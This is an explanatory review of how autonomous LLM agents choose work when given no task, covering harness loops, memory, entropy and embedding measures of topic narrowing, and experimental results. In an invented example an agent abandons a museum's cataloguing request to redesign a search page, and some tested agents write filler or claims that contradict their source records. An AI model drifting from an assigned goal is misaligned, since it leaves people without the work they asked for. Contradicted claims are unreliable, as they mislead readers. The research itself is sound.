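# Topic drift and task concentration in autonomous LLM agents working without human direction

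## What does it mean for an AI agent to choose its own work?

An autonomous LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, takes a long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. Usually somebody has given it a job, such as fixing a bug or summarising some papers. A self-directed agent is the same kind of program, but it picks its own tasks because nobody has assigned it one.

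*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports that when six commercial models ran without a task, some of them took up the same kind of activity in every run. Task concentration means that a large share of an agent's chosen work falls in a few domains. Topic drift means that the subject of the work changes as the agent runs, and sometimes the range of subjects also narrows. Knowing what an agent consists of and what text the model is given when it chooses its work helps explain how either could happen.

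### Model, harness and loop

*Harness Engineering* (2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start itself. The harness is ordinary software that does these things. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) sets four conditions: a loop that interleaves reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; some management of what text enters and leaves the model's context; and controls such as limits and checks.

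*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the loop inside Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's message. The model responds with either a final message or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls until the model produces a final message, which ends the turn and returns control to the user.

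A self-directed agent differs from a user-directed one in what happens after the model's closing message. No user is waiting, so the harness feeds that message back in as the start of another round. The model itself can be the same in both.

Toran Bruce Richards's AutoGPT and Yohei Nakajima's BabyAGI, two early autonomous agents, appeared in 2023. Szeider cites both as demonstrations of sustained autonomous operation, and says his own design differs from such work because it gives the agent no objective.

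### One cycle with no task

In Szeider's experiment, the harness starts every cycle with a system prompt (standing text that comes before everything else) containing the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." The prompt also includes an explanation that the agent's final response in each cycle is a private note to itself for the next one. The agent cannot run code, but it can write, read, search and delete memories in a small database and send messages to a human operator, who answers but does not usually start a conversation.

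In the first cycle, the model has only the system prompt and some instructions for the tools, so its choice of work has to come from those few lines and its training. In one run of OpenAI's o3, which Szeider labels O3-B, the agent first set itself the aim of building a knowledge base through exploration. It confirmed that it was free to do so, chose ant colonies, and outlined how ants behave and how programmers have turned that behaviour into routing algorithms. Each cycle is designed to end with a reflection and a plan, after which the harness calls the model again.

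From the second cycle on, the model's input still contains the sentence about doing what it wants, but it also includes the agent's own earlier messages and its plan for what to do next. In this run, those were about ants. By the fifth cycle, O3-B had invented a variant of the algorithm with a "negative pheromone" that repels the simulated ants. By the ninth, it had written a Python script to test the idea, and in the tenth it traced the script by hand and found four bugs, all without being asked.

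An agent with no assigned task can still have instructions. The same system prompt describes the agent as designed for continuous exploration and requires it to proactively choose what to explore, so a model that follows instructions will do something. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent built to set its own tasks, which did not look through the files around it unless the system prompt encouraged it to. Such experiments therefore show what models explore when a prompt tells them to explore. They are much weaker evidence on whether a model would do anything without that instruction.

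Saying that an agent "chooses" a subject describes its behaviour: it took up this subject out of all those it could have taken up. This doesn't show whether the model wants anything. The transcripts can easily mislead on this point because models write about their work as people do. O3-B, for example, recorded its satisfaction with one of its own formulas. Szeider thinks training on human-written text is the most plausible explanation for such passages and makes no claim of consciousness or sentience. Nachkov and colleagues write only that such agents appear to choose their goals, since the implementation and the system prompt always constrain them. A count of the subjects an agent worked on is the same whatever one believes about its inner life.

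### What the agent carries from one stretch of work to the next

Every model has a context window, which Bolin defines as the maximum number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that one call can use for input and output combined. An agent that runs long enough will fill the window, and the harness must then remove something from it.

Compaction is a common way to handle long conversations. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a much shorter list of items. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises its own history. It keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and resumes with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, which describes this process, warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes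 clear later.

Those rules make sense for an assigned coding job. They might affect a self-directed agent differently, because once a summary omits a subject, the agent may have no record of considering it, while the subject it worked on last stays in its context. This is an inference from how compaction works, not a measured result.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that keeps an append-only log of everything that happened in a session, separate from the context window. The harness selects which parts of the log to pass to the model, so the full record can survive even when the model no longer sees it. Anyone who studies topic drift will want to work from a log of this kind. The agent works from the context window, which can look quite different from the log after a few days.

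In a cold start, a session begins with "no memory of what came before," as Anthropic put it in a quote published by VentureBeat. The agent remembers only what the harness loads from files. The usual remedy is to let the agent leave itself notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between sessions. Anthropic reports that when Claude played Pokémon in a demonstration, it read its own notes after each reset and resumed training sequences that lasted for hours.

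In that game, the notes kept the agent on its subject across a complete loss of context, as the designers had hoped. Missing notes can also keep an agent on the same subject, because it doesn't know what it has already done. Nachkov and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a short-term memory that emptied after every run and a file it could write to as long-term memory. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, and proposed the same task again in the next run. Sometimes it repeated a task because it had recorded the result but not what the task was. Encouraging it to store the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied tasks across runs. These are qualitative observations of one small model, without counts, but the mechanism is simple enough that it could affect any agent that relies on notes.

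Each cycle in Szeider's study begins with the full message history of the run, so his agents are unlikely to have repeated themselves because they forgot what they had done. The Qwen agent could have repeated itself for that reason. Any comparison of what agents choose in different studies should therefore account for what each agent could remember.

### Where the situation arises in practice

People leave agents running with little to do, though very few tell an agent to do whatever it likes. The designers of the harness then have to decide how much freedom to allow.

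*GenericAgent* (2026), a paper on an agent of the same name, documents an overnight session in which the agent receives no explicit task and selects its work from built-in patrol and self-improvement routines. The session starts when the system detects that the user has been away for more than 30 minutes. The policy allows inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance, and rules out publishing, payments and destructive changes.

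Claude Code gives the agent a more limited choice of work. A user can start a repeating loop without supplying a prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation for scheduled tasks, the agent then continues unfinished work from the conversation, tends to the current pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review), and finally runs cleanup passes such as bug hunts. It does not start new initiatives outside that scope, but the model still chooses which parts of the code to examine for bugs.

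Other agents wake on a schedule. OpenClaw, an agent program that can message its user over chat apps, wakes its agent every 30 minutes by default to read a checklist file. If the file is blank, the harness skips the run to save money, but if the file is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Deleting the file therefore gives the agent more latitude than emptying it, which most users probably wouldn't guess. The default prompt does supply a fixed reply for when nothing needs attention.

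Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, has a similar feature. The company's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a "don't-invent-work guard", which tells an idle agent to reply briefly and stop when nothing meaningful has changed, so that it doesn't generate busywork. The designers evidently thought busywork likely enough to write a rule against it, though they publish no figures on how often it happens. Agents in these settings can also run with little supervision. Anthropic's cloud "routines", for example, start on triggers and run without approval prompts, so no person has to look at what the agent is doing until it has finished.

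Research loops are a mixed case. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system called autoresearch, in which an agent runs experiments one after another. According to Fortune (2026), the human supplies a metric to optimise, a fixed time limit for each experiment and a plain text file of instructions and constraints. The human therefore sets the goal, but the agent chooses the next experiment, and its choices could still cluster around one kind of idea.

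An agent also has to choose some of its own work when its instructions are vague. Szeider suggests that the tendencies he observed might appear in deployed agents during idle periods, when a task is ambiguous, or while an agent recovers from an error. That is a reasonable guess, but he did not test it in deployment. On tasks that were ambiguous by design, Nachkov and colleagues found that their agent often gave up early or explored too little, which is a different failure from drifting to a favourite subject.

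### Four patterns that are easy to confuse

Several different things can make an agent's log look repetitive or off-topic. The examples below are invented.

Suppose a researcher starts the same model twenty times with an empty memory and no task, and in fourteen of the runs it begins by writing a program that simulates flocking birds. This is task concentration across fresh runs, and flocking is the model's default theme. The result describes only where the model starts, given that prompt and those tools. It doesn't show that any run narrowed its range of subjects, since each of the fourteen may have gone on to a dozen others.

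To tell whether an agent's topics narrowed during a long run, we have to compare its later work with its earlier work. Suppose an agent writes about bread, sorting algorithms, Roman roads and sonnets in the first fifty of 300 cycles, and almost entirely about Roman roads in the last fifty. Its topics have drifted, and their range has shrunk. An agent that moved from roads to canals to lighthouses, one subject at a time, would drift without narrowing. One that simulated flocking birds in every cycle would be extremely concentrated without drifting. Real runs are harder to classify. O3-B went from biology to mathematics to code in ten cycles, but all ten were about ants, so whether it drifted depends on how coarse the categories are.

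Goal drift is a gradual departure from a goal that a human assigned. Suppose a museum asks an agent to catalogue 4,000 photographs, and two days later the agent has catalogued 900 and is redesigning the search page. This is goal drift because the agent has departed from the museum's request, regardless of how varied its work is. An agent without an assigned goal cannot drift in this sense, but it shows topic drift if it drops a plan it made for itself and takes up another subject.

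An agent is idling when it has not chosen any work. For example, it might wake every half hour, find no messages, and reply that nothing needs attention, 48 times a day. Counting those replies as a category of work would make the agent look highly concentrated, while discarding them would leave no data for that day. Some cases are borderline, such as an agent that spends each waking rereading and tidying its own notes, which looks like activity in the log but produces nothing. How often any of this happens depends heavily on the prompt. Szeider's wording pushes an agent to find something to explore, while OpenClaw's default wording gives it a stock phrase for having nothing to do, so the same model could look busy under one and idle under the other.

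## How can narrowing be measured?

Two people can read the same log and disagree about whether the agent's work narrowed, so researchers try to measure narrowing, mainly in two ways. One is to sort the work into categories and calculate how evenly the agent spreads its effort across them. The other is to calculate how far apart the agent's texts are in meaning, which doesn't require categories. Either measure can mislead, often because it comes from too few sessions or lacks a sensible baseline.

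### Entropy and evenness

Shannon entropy is the standard measure of spread over categories. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, describe it as a quantification of uncertainty. For an agent's log, it measures how hard it would be to guess the category of a session picked at random. If p is the share of sessions in a category, then

H = −Σ p log₂ p

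where the sum runs over all the categories. With base-2 logarithms the answer is in bits. (Some papers use natural logarithms, which give nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.) An agent that always does the same kind of thing scores zero. With K categories the maximum is log₂ K, which an agent reaches by using them all equally. Evenness is the entropy divided by that maximum.

One self-directed agent, for example, published figures about its own sessions, which it sorted into six types: building, analysis, writing, social activity, exploring and helping its human. This is a single agent's self-report, and the counts below are reconstructed from the shares it published. Its first fourteen sessions fell into four of the six types.

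| Sessions of one type | Share (p) | log₂(1/p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.429 | 1.222 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 2.222 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.214 | 2.222 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 2.807 | 0.401 |
| Total: 14 | 1 | | 1.877 |

The maximum entropy for six types is log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, so 1.877 bits is an evenness of 72.6%. The agent then began consulting a log of its recent activities before each choice. Twenty sessions with the log split 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 across the six types, an entropy of 2.571 bits and an evenness of 99.5%.

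The evenness of 72.6% depends on counting all six types. If we count only the four that the agent used, the maximum is 2 bits and the evenness of the same fourteen sessions is 93.9%. Both calculations are legitimate, so a reported evenness is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives K, the number of types counted.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which categories the agent used or in what order. An agent that mostly explores one week and mostly builds the next can have the same entropy in both weeks, even though its main activity has changed. Entropy can therefore miss topic drift, although it can reveal narrowing.

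Papers apply the same entropy formula to different things. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) applies it to the tools an agent calls, where a low value may only mean that the agent is appropriately specialised. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) criticises the use of token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next word fragment, as a guide to exploration. A model can keep token entropy high by varying its wording while its reasoning as a whole makes no useful progress. High token entropy is therefore almost no evidence that an agent is covering a wide range of subjects.

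### Small samples look narrower than they are

An agent that has run only one session has a measured entropy of zero, whatever its habits are. This is an extreme case of a general bias. Arora and colleagues prove that the usual "plug-in" method, which puts the observed shares straight into the formula, underestimates the true entropy on average. When data are scarce, the main source of this bias is categories that haven't turned up yet, according to *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025). For example, fourteen rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 42% of the time.

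A simple fix, the Miller–Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2N) nats, where N is the number of observations. For fourteen sessions over six types, this is 5/28, or 0.18 nats, which is about 0.26 bits. An agent that picked among the six types at random with equal probability would therefore score about 2.3 bits on average over fourteen sessions, an evenness of roughly 89%. It is fairer to compare the agent's 72.6% with this figure than with 100%.

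Random, even choice would produce a split at least as concentrated as 6, 3, 3, 2 about 3% of the time, based on adding up the probabilities of all the possible splits. That is moderate evidence of real concentration. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, which they may not be if the agent reads its own notes.

The twenty later sessions are unusual in the opposite direction. The agent scored 2.571 bits, while choosing uniformly at random among the six types would average about 2.39. Its split of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3 is as even as twenty sessions can get, and random choice would produce one that even only about 1.3% of the time. The pattern looks more like rotation through the types than free choice. The difference in sample size accounts for only about 0.08 of the 0.69 bits between the two samples' scores.

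The bias depends on the number of observations relative to the number of categories, so it can persist even in large samples. Arora and colleagues repeated an earlier study of the association between gendered nouns and the adjectives that modify them. In Spanish, with more than 21,000 observations, a better estimator reduced the measured association from 20.5% to 10.5%. Sorting an agent's work into hundreds of fine-grained topics could lead to the same problem.

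### Measuring distance in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to study Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents post. The embedding model turned each post or comment into 3,072 numbers, which we can picture as an arrow of length one. The cosine distance between two texts is one minus the dot product of their arrows. It is 0 when the arrows point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles.

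To measure the diversity of one agent's output in one week, they calculate

D = 1 − (nR² − 1)/(n − 1)

where n is the number of texts and R is the length of the average arrow. If all the arrows point the same way, R is 1 and D is 0. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel out, so R shrinks and D rises.

Suppose an agent writes three posts, two of them identical and the third unrelated, with its arrow at right angles to theirs. The average arrow has components of 2/3 in one direction and 1/3 in the other, so R² = 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Then nR² = 5/3, and D = 1 − (5/3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 2/3. The three pairs of posts are at distances 0, 1 and 1, and the mean of those is also 2/3. D always equals the mean distance between all pairs of texts, so the formula gives that mean without comparing each pair.

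The simpler expression 1 − R² would give 4/9 here, because it includes each post's zero distance from itself. D leaves out these self-comparisons, so unlike plug-in entropy, it isn't biased downward when an agent has posted little. The estimate is still noisy for a week with only two posts, and D can't be computed for a week with one.

In practice, the distance between texts with nothing in common is below 1. Lai and colleagues report about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different Reddit users.

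The study's distance-to-peers measure shows how much an agent's texts differ from those of other agents. For each text, the study finds the five nearest texts by other agents in the same week, with at most one per agent, and averages the five distances. It then averages the results over all the agent's texts. An agent that posts about the same obscure hobby every day could score near zero for its own diversity but high for distance to peers. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.70, but 37% of the agents in the top fifth for their own diversity were outside the top fifth for distance to peers. An agent's own diversity is therefore the better measure of whether its work has narrowed. Distance to peers also depends on how many texts are available for comparison, since a bigger pool will usually contain a closer match, so the study caps the pool at 250,000 texts a week.

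Lai and colleagues caution that embedding distance responds to genre, length and a model's characteristic phrasing as well as to topic. They excluded texts in non-Latin scripts from their comparison with Reddit because the script alone put those texts far from nearly everything else. An agent that settles into a fixed template for its posts might therefore lose some measured diversity even if its subjects stay as varied as before. D also doesn't identify the subject an agent has narrowed to, so when it falls, somebody still has to read the posts. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes the usual measures of diversity in model output on similar grounds and supplements them with an analysis by topic.

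### Different wording, same kind of work

*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) studies research loops in which an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small model and keeps the edits that improve a score. It measures the diversity of the edits at three levels. Surface diversity is the average character-level difference between pairs of the last twenty accepted edits. Semantic diversity is the number of still-active clusters of edits with similar purposes, found by embedding a one-sentence description of each edit's purpose. Mechanism entropy is the Shannon entropy of the same twenty edits over nine categories, such as architecture, data and learning-rate schedule.

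Their examples show why measuring variety at one level isn't enough. Early in one run, the agent swapped a normalisation layer, lengthened the text the model trains on, and added dropout, a way of reducing overfitting. Between iterations 257 and 289, it lengthened the warm-up period from 200 to 240 steps, moved an optimiser setting from 0.97 to 0.96, stretched the learning-rate schedule, lowered the learning rate slightly, and cut the warm-up to 220 steps. A character-level comparison finds plenty of variety in these five later edits because they touch different lines and numbers, but all of them adjust the optimiser or its schedule.

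On one of the tasks, surface diversity stayed between 0.66 and 0.68 while mechanism entropy fell from 1.76 to 1.18 nats. Twenty edits is a small sample for nine categories, so both entropy values are probably too low. But the window is the same size throughout, so the small sample can't easily explain the fall.

Comments on Moltbook are a second case of misleading variety. In *Interaction Theater*, Shekkizhar and Earle (2026) measured how much each agent repeats itself by compressing pairs of its comments together, since repeated text compresses well. By this test, 67.5% of the agents varied their comments a great deal. Yet 65% of comments shared no distinguishing vocabulary with the post they appeared under. Some of these might have discussed the same topic in other words, but when Shekkizhar and Earle checked with embeddings, only 29% of the comments that shared no content words with their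 post were meaningfully related to it. This is evidence about relevance, not narrowing, but it shows that varied wording guarantees little about content.

### How the choice of categories affects the result

O3-B's ten cycles on ants have an entropy of zero if we sort them by subject, but not if we sort them by discipline.

The worked example has this problem too. Its six types are kinds of activity, so the agent could have built a price tracker, written about prices and analysed prices, and still scored 99.5%. The agent also assigned the labels itself. The score therefore shows only that the labels varied, not that the subjects did.

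He and colleagues tested how much their categories mattered by recalculating the fall in entropy under other schemes. The fall was 0.42 nats with four broad categories, 0.58 with the original nine, and 0.79 with seventeen narrow ones. Ten random regroupings into nine categories gave 0.51 on average, and so did 300 edits labelled by people. Entropy fell every time, so the direction of the change seems robust, but the size of the fall nearly doubled between the coarsest scheme and the finest. The size therefore can't be compared across studies that use different categories. They also fixed the nine categories before their own runs, using 187 edits from other systems, so they could not have drawn the boundaries to suit their result.

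### How varied could the work have been?

An agent's surroundings limit how varied its activity can be. Szeider's agents could not run code, so any count of their activities will lean towards writing and reflection, regardless of the model's tendencies. On Moltbook, a comment answers somebody else's post, so the feed partly determines its subject. If the whole feed turned to one theme, an agent's comments could narrow without any change in the agent.

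Human writing is one possible baseline. Lai and colleagues applied their formula to Reddit users and got an average D of 0.79 within a week, against 0.49 for comparable Moltbook agents. The gap is large, but they did not match the two groups on topic, volume or platform. Some of the gap may come from Reddit's thousands of specialised communities.

Random pairings can also serve as a baseline. Shekkizhar and Earle score a comment by its similarity to its own post minus its average similarity to ten random posts, so that bland phrases that would fit anywhere don't raise the score. They also measure new information in a thread, and found that by the fifteenth comment only 32.3% of the words were new to the thread. This result is harder to interpret because common words recur in any growing thread, so we would need to compare it with human threads to learn much about agents.

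Lai and colleagues compare agents by ranking them against others active in the same week, which removes the effect of changes across the platform. But ranking also hides any narrowing that all the agents share equally. If every agent became half as diverse, the ranks would not change. For trends over time, Lai and colleagues use the raw distances.

### A narrow start or a falling trend?

A D of 0.50 in an agent's eighth week shows narrowing only if D was higher in earlier weeks. An average over the whole run doesn't separate the starting level of D from its later change. The entropy of the fourteen sessions in the worked example likewise suggests concentration but can't show whether it grew.

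To find a trend, we calculate the measure over successive stretches of the run. With entropy, the stretches should contain equal numbers of sessions, because small-sample bias could otherwise make a short early stretch look narrow and hide a real decline later. A single long run is weak evidence about where a model tends to start, since in a run of 300 cycles, the 299 choices after the first may depend on it.

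The average variety of topics across many agents can fall even if no agent changes. If the most varied agents stop posting after a week, the remaining agents will be narrower on average than the original group. Lai and colleagues deal with this by following the same 1,793 agents through their first four weeks.

They also had to separate the effects of an agent's age from changes over calendar time, since an agent's user might switch it to a new model or the platform might change as the agent gets older. So they compared the same agent at different ages, and also compared older and younger agents within the same week. Within-agent diversity declined with age in both comparisons. Distance from human writing rose as agents aged, but did not differ between older and younger agents in the same week. The rise was therefore a change over calendar time that agents of all ages shared. With only the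 first comparison, it would have looked like an effect of ageing.

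## What do agents choose when nobody gives them a task?

Researchers have left agents without a task in several different settings. Many agents given only a small database and a way to contact a human operator wrote about their own nature. Agents given a clean computer wrote programs. Most agents given a folder of public-service records read the files and produced nothing, and one agent on a simulated island set up a game of bowling. Models differ in what they choose to do, but the setting also strongly affects their choices, so a description of what a model does when left alone is of little use unless it includes the setting.

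### Models that made the same choice every time

Szeider ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles a run, and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents chose a project and carried it through, as O3-B did with its work on ants. Some experimented on themselves, and others philosophised about what they are.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy of its own nature |
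|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Some of the experiments were quite orderly. One Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its ninth cycle by messaging the operator about predictability in complex systems. Instead, it began by reading its stored description of itself. It recorded the prediction as false and revised the experiment to predict kinds of action rather than specific ones.

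One of the Opus agents began with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship remains the same ship after its owners replace every plank. It applied the puzzle to itself, then moved on to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, a theory of consciousness, and chaos theory. It finished by considering what it means to talk with an operator who will die.

Three of the six models followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. Randomly shuffling the 18 labels among the 18 runs would produce three or more such models only about 1% of the time, so the models very probably differ. The evidence that any model always behaves the same way is much weaker, because a model that builds projects 70% of the time would still build them in all three runs about a third of the time.

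Szeider also set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, between 0 and 0.2. Runs from the same prompt tend to resemble each other at such low temperatures, though Grok 4 ran at 0 and still produced three different patterns. The patterns are also not sharply separated. For example, Szeider counts one Grok agent's framework for simulating emotions as a project but notes its "philosophical undertones".

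Ou (2026), in *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, describes a narrower kind of consistency. Ou gave an agent a clean computer and told it only to decide for itself what to do. The agent set a goal, carried it out, restarted, looked at what the previous round had left behind, and set another goal. Ou ran each model for 42 iterations.

Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to a few simple rules, and kept adding displays and rules to it. Codex built a to-do app with a web front end and a separate server. By the end, both programs were unmaintainable. Claude had put everything into one file of tens of thousands of lines, while Codex had split its app into parts whose dependencies were impossible to follow.

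Each agent stayed with its program within a run, which isn't surprising because every new round began with the old code in the folder. The restarts are more informative because Ou used a new machine and a new context. Codex went back to the to-do app, and Claude went back to the Game of Life, although its programming language changed between restarts. The Game of Life therefore looks like Claude's default theme in this setting.

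This is an informal experiment, written up as an essay. Ou writes that he restarted "multiple times", but the strength of the evidence depends on how many. Even if Claude built the Game of Life in only 55% of fresh starts, it would build it in five out of five about one time in twenty. Twenty in a row would be much stronger evidence, pointing to a rate of at least 86% by the same standard. Codex is the name of both a coding agent and OpenAI's coding models, so part of the contrast may come from the software around the models.

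The one small overlap between the two studies is that Szeider's Opus agent also took up the Game of Life, at some point between its second and fourth cycles, to think about its own intentions. But it then moved on to other subjects, and one run of a possibly different Claude model is weak evidence of a shared preference.

### Agents that read everything and wrote nothing

Both of those experiments gave the agents nothing in particular to work on. For *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four folders of invented public-service records: a city's participatory budget, a hospital's ward planning, a college's course catalogue and the monitoring of a region's waterways. Each folder contains unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision or figures that don't agree, and an agent could resolve all of it from the records. A specialist in each field checked that the material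 was plausible.

The agents could list, read and write files, create folders, run restricted Python code, or finish. Nothing in a folder changed unless the agent changed it, and no colleagues replied or deadlines moved. Kozachek and Srivastava wanted a static environment because in a live workplace it is hard to tell whether an agent set its own direction or merely responded to an event. They accept that an agent that acts in response to events will look passive in their test.

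Each of ten models ran 15 times in each of the four folders under each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. Three of the prompts are open-ended: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth is a baseline request for a short summary file. 86.0% of the baseline runs produced something, so most of the agents were able to write files.

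Under the open-ended prompts, agents read the records in 96.9% of runs, but 80.3% of runs were idle, which in this study means that the agent wrote no file and kept going until it ran out of turns or time. Most of these idle agents were only reading. In another 2.7% of runs, the agent read at least five files and stopped without writing, and in 6.3% it wrote only filler, such as a file containing "hello world". In 9.3% of runs the agent wrote something accurate about the records, and in the remaining 1.4% it wrote something the records contradict.

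Kozachek and Srivastava also report a looser measure. In 18.7% of runs, the agent made something or set itself a task in at least one turn. Some of these runs also count as idle, because an agent can announce a task and never write a file.

Across all 2,400 runs, including the baseline, agents spent 84.1% of their turns exploring, and in about a third of those turns they reread files. In one run, Mistral-Small read the README on turn 1 and again on turn 50. The distribution of turns across the nine kinds has an entropy of about 1.0 bit, out of a possible 3.17, or an evenness of 31%. The turns were therefore heavily concentrated in one type of activity rather than in one subject.

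Some agents may have been waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to address a user. Kozachek and Srivastava note that their method records these runs as inaction. Waiting for instructions explains only part of the result, since in 51.7% of runs the agent wrote no file and didn't say it needed an instruction.

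The average also depends on which models were tested. Kozachek and Srivastava worked on an academic budget, and most of their models are small, old or both. They had also run the same models in a nearly empty sandbox. The table gives the share of open-ended runs that produced something under the looser measure.

| Model | Nearly empty sandbox | Public-service folders |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 98.7% | 90.0% |
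| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.3% | 33.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.7% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Apertus-8B accounts for nearly half of the 18.7% average, and the median model produced something in only about 4% of runs. (Gemma's zero in the sandbox means little, because the harness couldn't parse more than half of its turns there.)

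Apertus and Llama produced the most, although they were two of the smallest models. Much of their output was worthless, and in 52% of its open-ended runs, Apertus wrote only filler. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote an accurate file more often than any other model, in 37.2% of its runs, but it also wrote a contradicting one in 13.3%. The 80.3% figure may not hold for the leading models of 2026, none of which were tested.

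Comparing the two columns gives better evidence about the models themselves. Giving the agents real records hardly changed the overall rate, which was 16.0% in the sandbox, and the difference could easily be chance. Individual models' rates rose or fell a good deal, but their ranking stayed largely the same, with a rank correlation of 0.79. When Kozachek and Srivastava repeated the "Do what you want." runs in the budget folder, nine of the ten models kept their most frequent outcome, although a newer Claude model had replaced Sonnet 4 by then. A model's tendency to produce anything at all therefore seems fairly stable.

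### How far the prompt and the tools decide

The model's output looks less stable. Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both Szeider's study and Kozachek and Srivastava's. In Szeider's, it experimented on itself twice and philosophised once. In Kozachek and Srivastava's public-service folders, when it produced something, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. Someone who saw only those summaries would not have guessed that the model's default in the other study was to investigate its own mind. The prompt, tools, temperature and run length all differed between the studies, so we can't say which caused the difference.

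Much of Szeider's prompt describes the agent's own situation, and the tools give it access only to its memories and the operator. In 11 of the 18 runs, the agent made itself the subject, and the setup very likely contributed to this.

The setup can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 and o3 had the same prompt and tools, and neither made its own nature the subject in six runs.

The operator's replies are a further complication, because the models that wrote most about themselves also sent the operator the most messages. Sonnet averaged 8.3 messages per run, Opus 7.7 and Gemini 5.3, against 2.3 for GPT-5, 2.0 for Grok and 0.7 for o3. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini therefore received the most human input, and some of it visibly changed what they did.

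The Gemini agent in the prediction experiment asked about its purpose, learned that the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent has freedom, and then chose emergence as its first topic. The Opus agent dropped an argument about Gödel's theorems after the operator challenged it, and its closing thoughts on finitude came from the operator's remark about being mortal. The replies may have deepened these interests without creating them, since the Opus agent had said in the first cycle that it was fascinated by its own situation.

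Szeider tested no other prompt or set of tools, and lists different tools as future work. Kozachek and Srivastava tested rewordings, but only with two small models. They replaced "Do what you want." with phrases such as "It is entirely up to you what you do.", also reworded the no-task prompt, and collected 320 runs.

Llama produced something in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the wording and the folder, but every file it wrote was filler. Whatever Qwen wrote was accurate. In the education folder, Qwen stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original wording, in none under one paraphrase, and in all under another. These percentages are rough because each combination had only ten runs. They suggest that small changes in wording have more effect on how much an agent does than on what kind of thing it does.

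### Thirty hours on an island

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger change to the prompt and let the agents run for much longer. Its agent, Eko, is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 in a harness that gives it a body on a simulated island. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and raised platforms, the tallest of which is called the Spire. Eko receives a text description of every object and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

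Thirteen Eko agents ran separately for 30 hours each. Every hour, the harness ended each agent's session and reset the island, but the agent kept a folder of files, including a log of what had happened and a file of knowledge and techniques.

The instructions don't name an activity. A session starts with the single word "Begin". An instruction file called SOUL.md describes the agent as "naturally curious", easily bored and eager to explore. Whenever the agent ends its turn, the harness sends the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

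The agents stacked cubes into towers, climbed, laid out pictures on the ground and tested the physics of the island. Agent 9 set up cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. It also mounted the ring on a platform as a basketball hoop. When it lost the ring in the sea, it built a heart out of cubes as a memorial.

The 13 agents had the same model, the same prompt and the same starting island, but their histories diverged. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built a tower of ten blocks or more. Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform. It drew figures on the ground in 25 consecutive sessions, among them a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat. At the start of a session, it would check its list of earlier figures and pick a shape that wasn't on it. Its work therefore covered many subjects but consisted almost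 entirely of drawing.

Agent 12 probably avoided climbing because of its own notes. It had recorded, as verified, that jumping gives only a tiny lift, and added "Climbing is a dead end". The other agents climbed by jumping. Cloos and colleagues did not delete the note to see whether agent 12 would then climb, so we can't be sure that the note was the cause.

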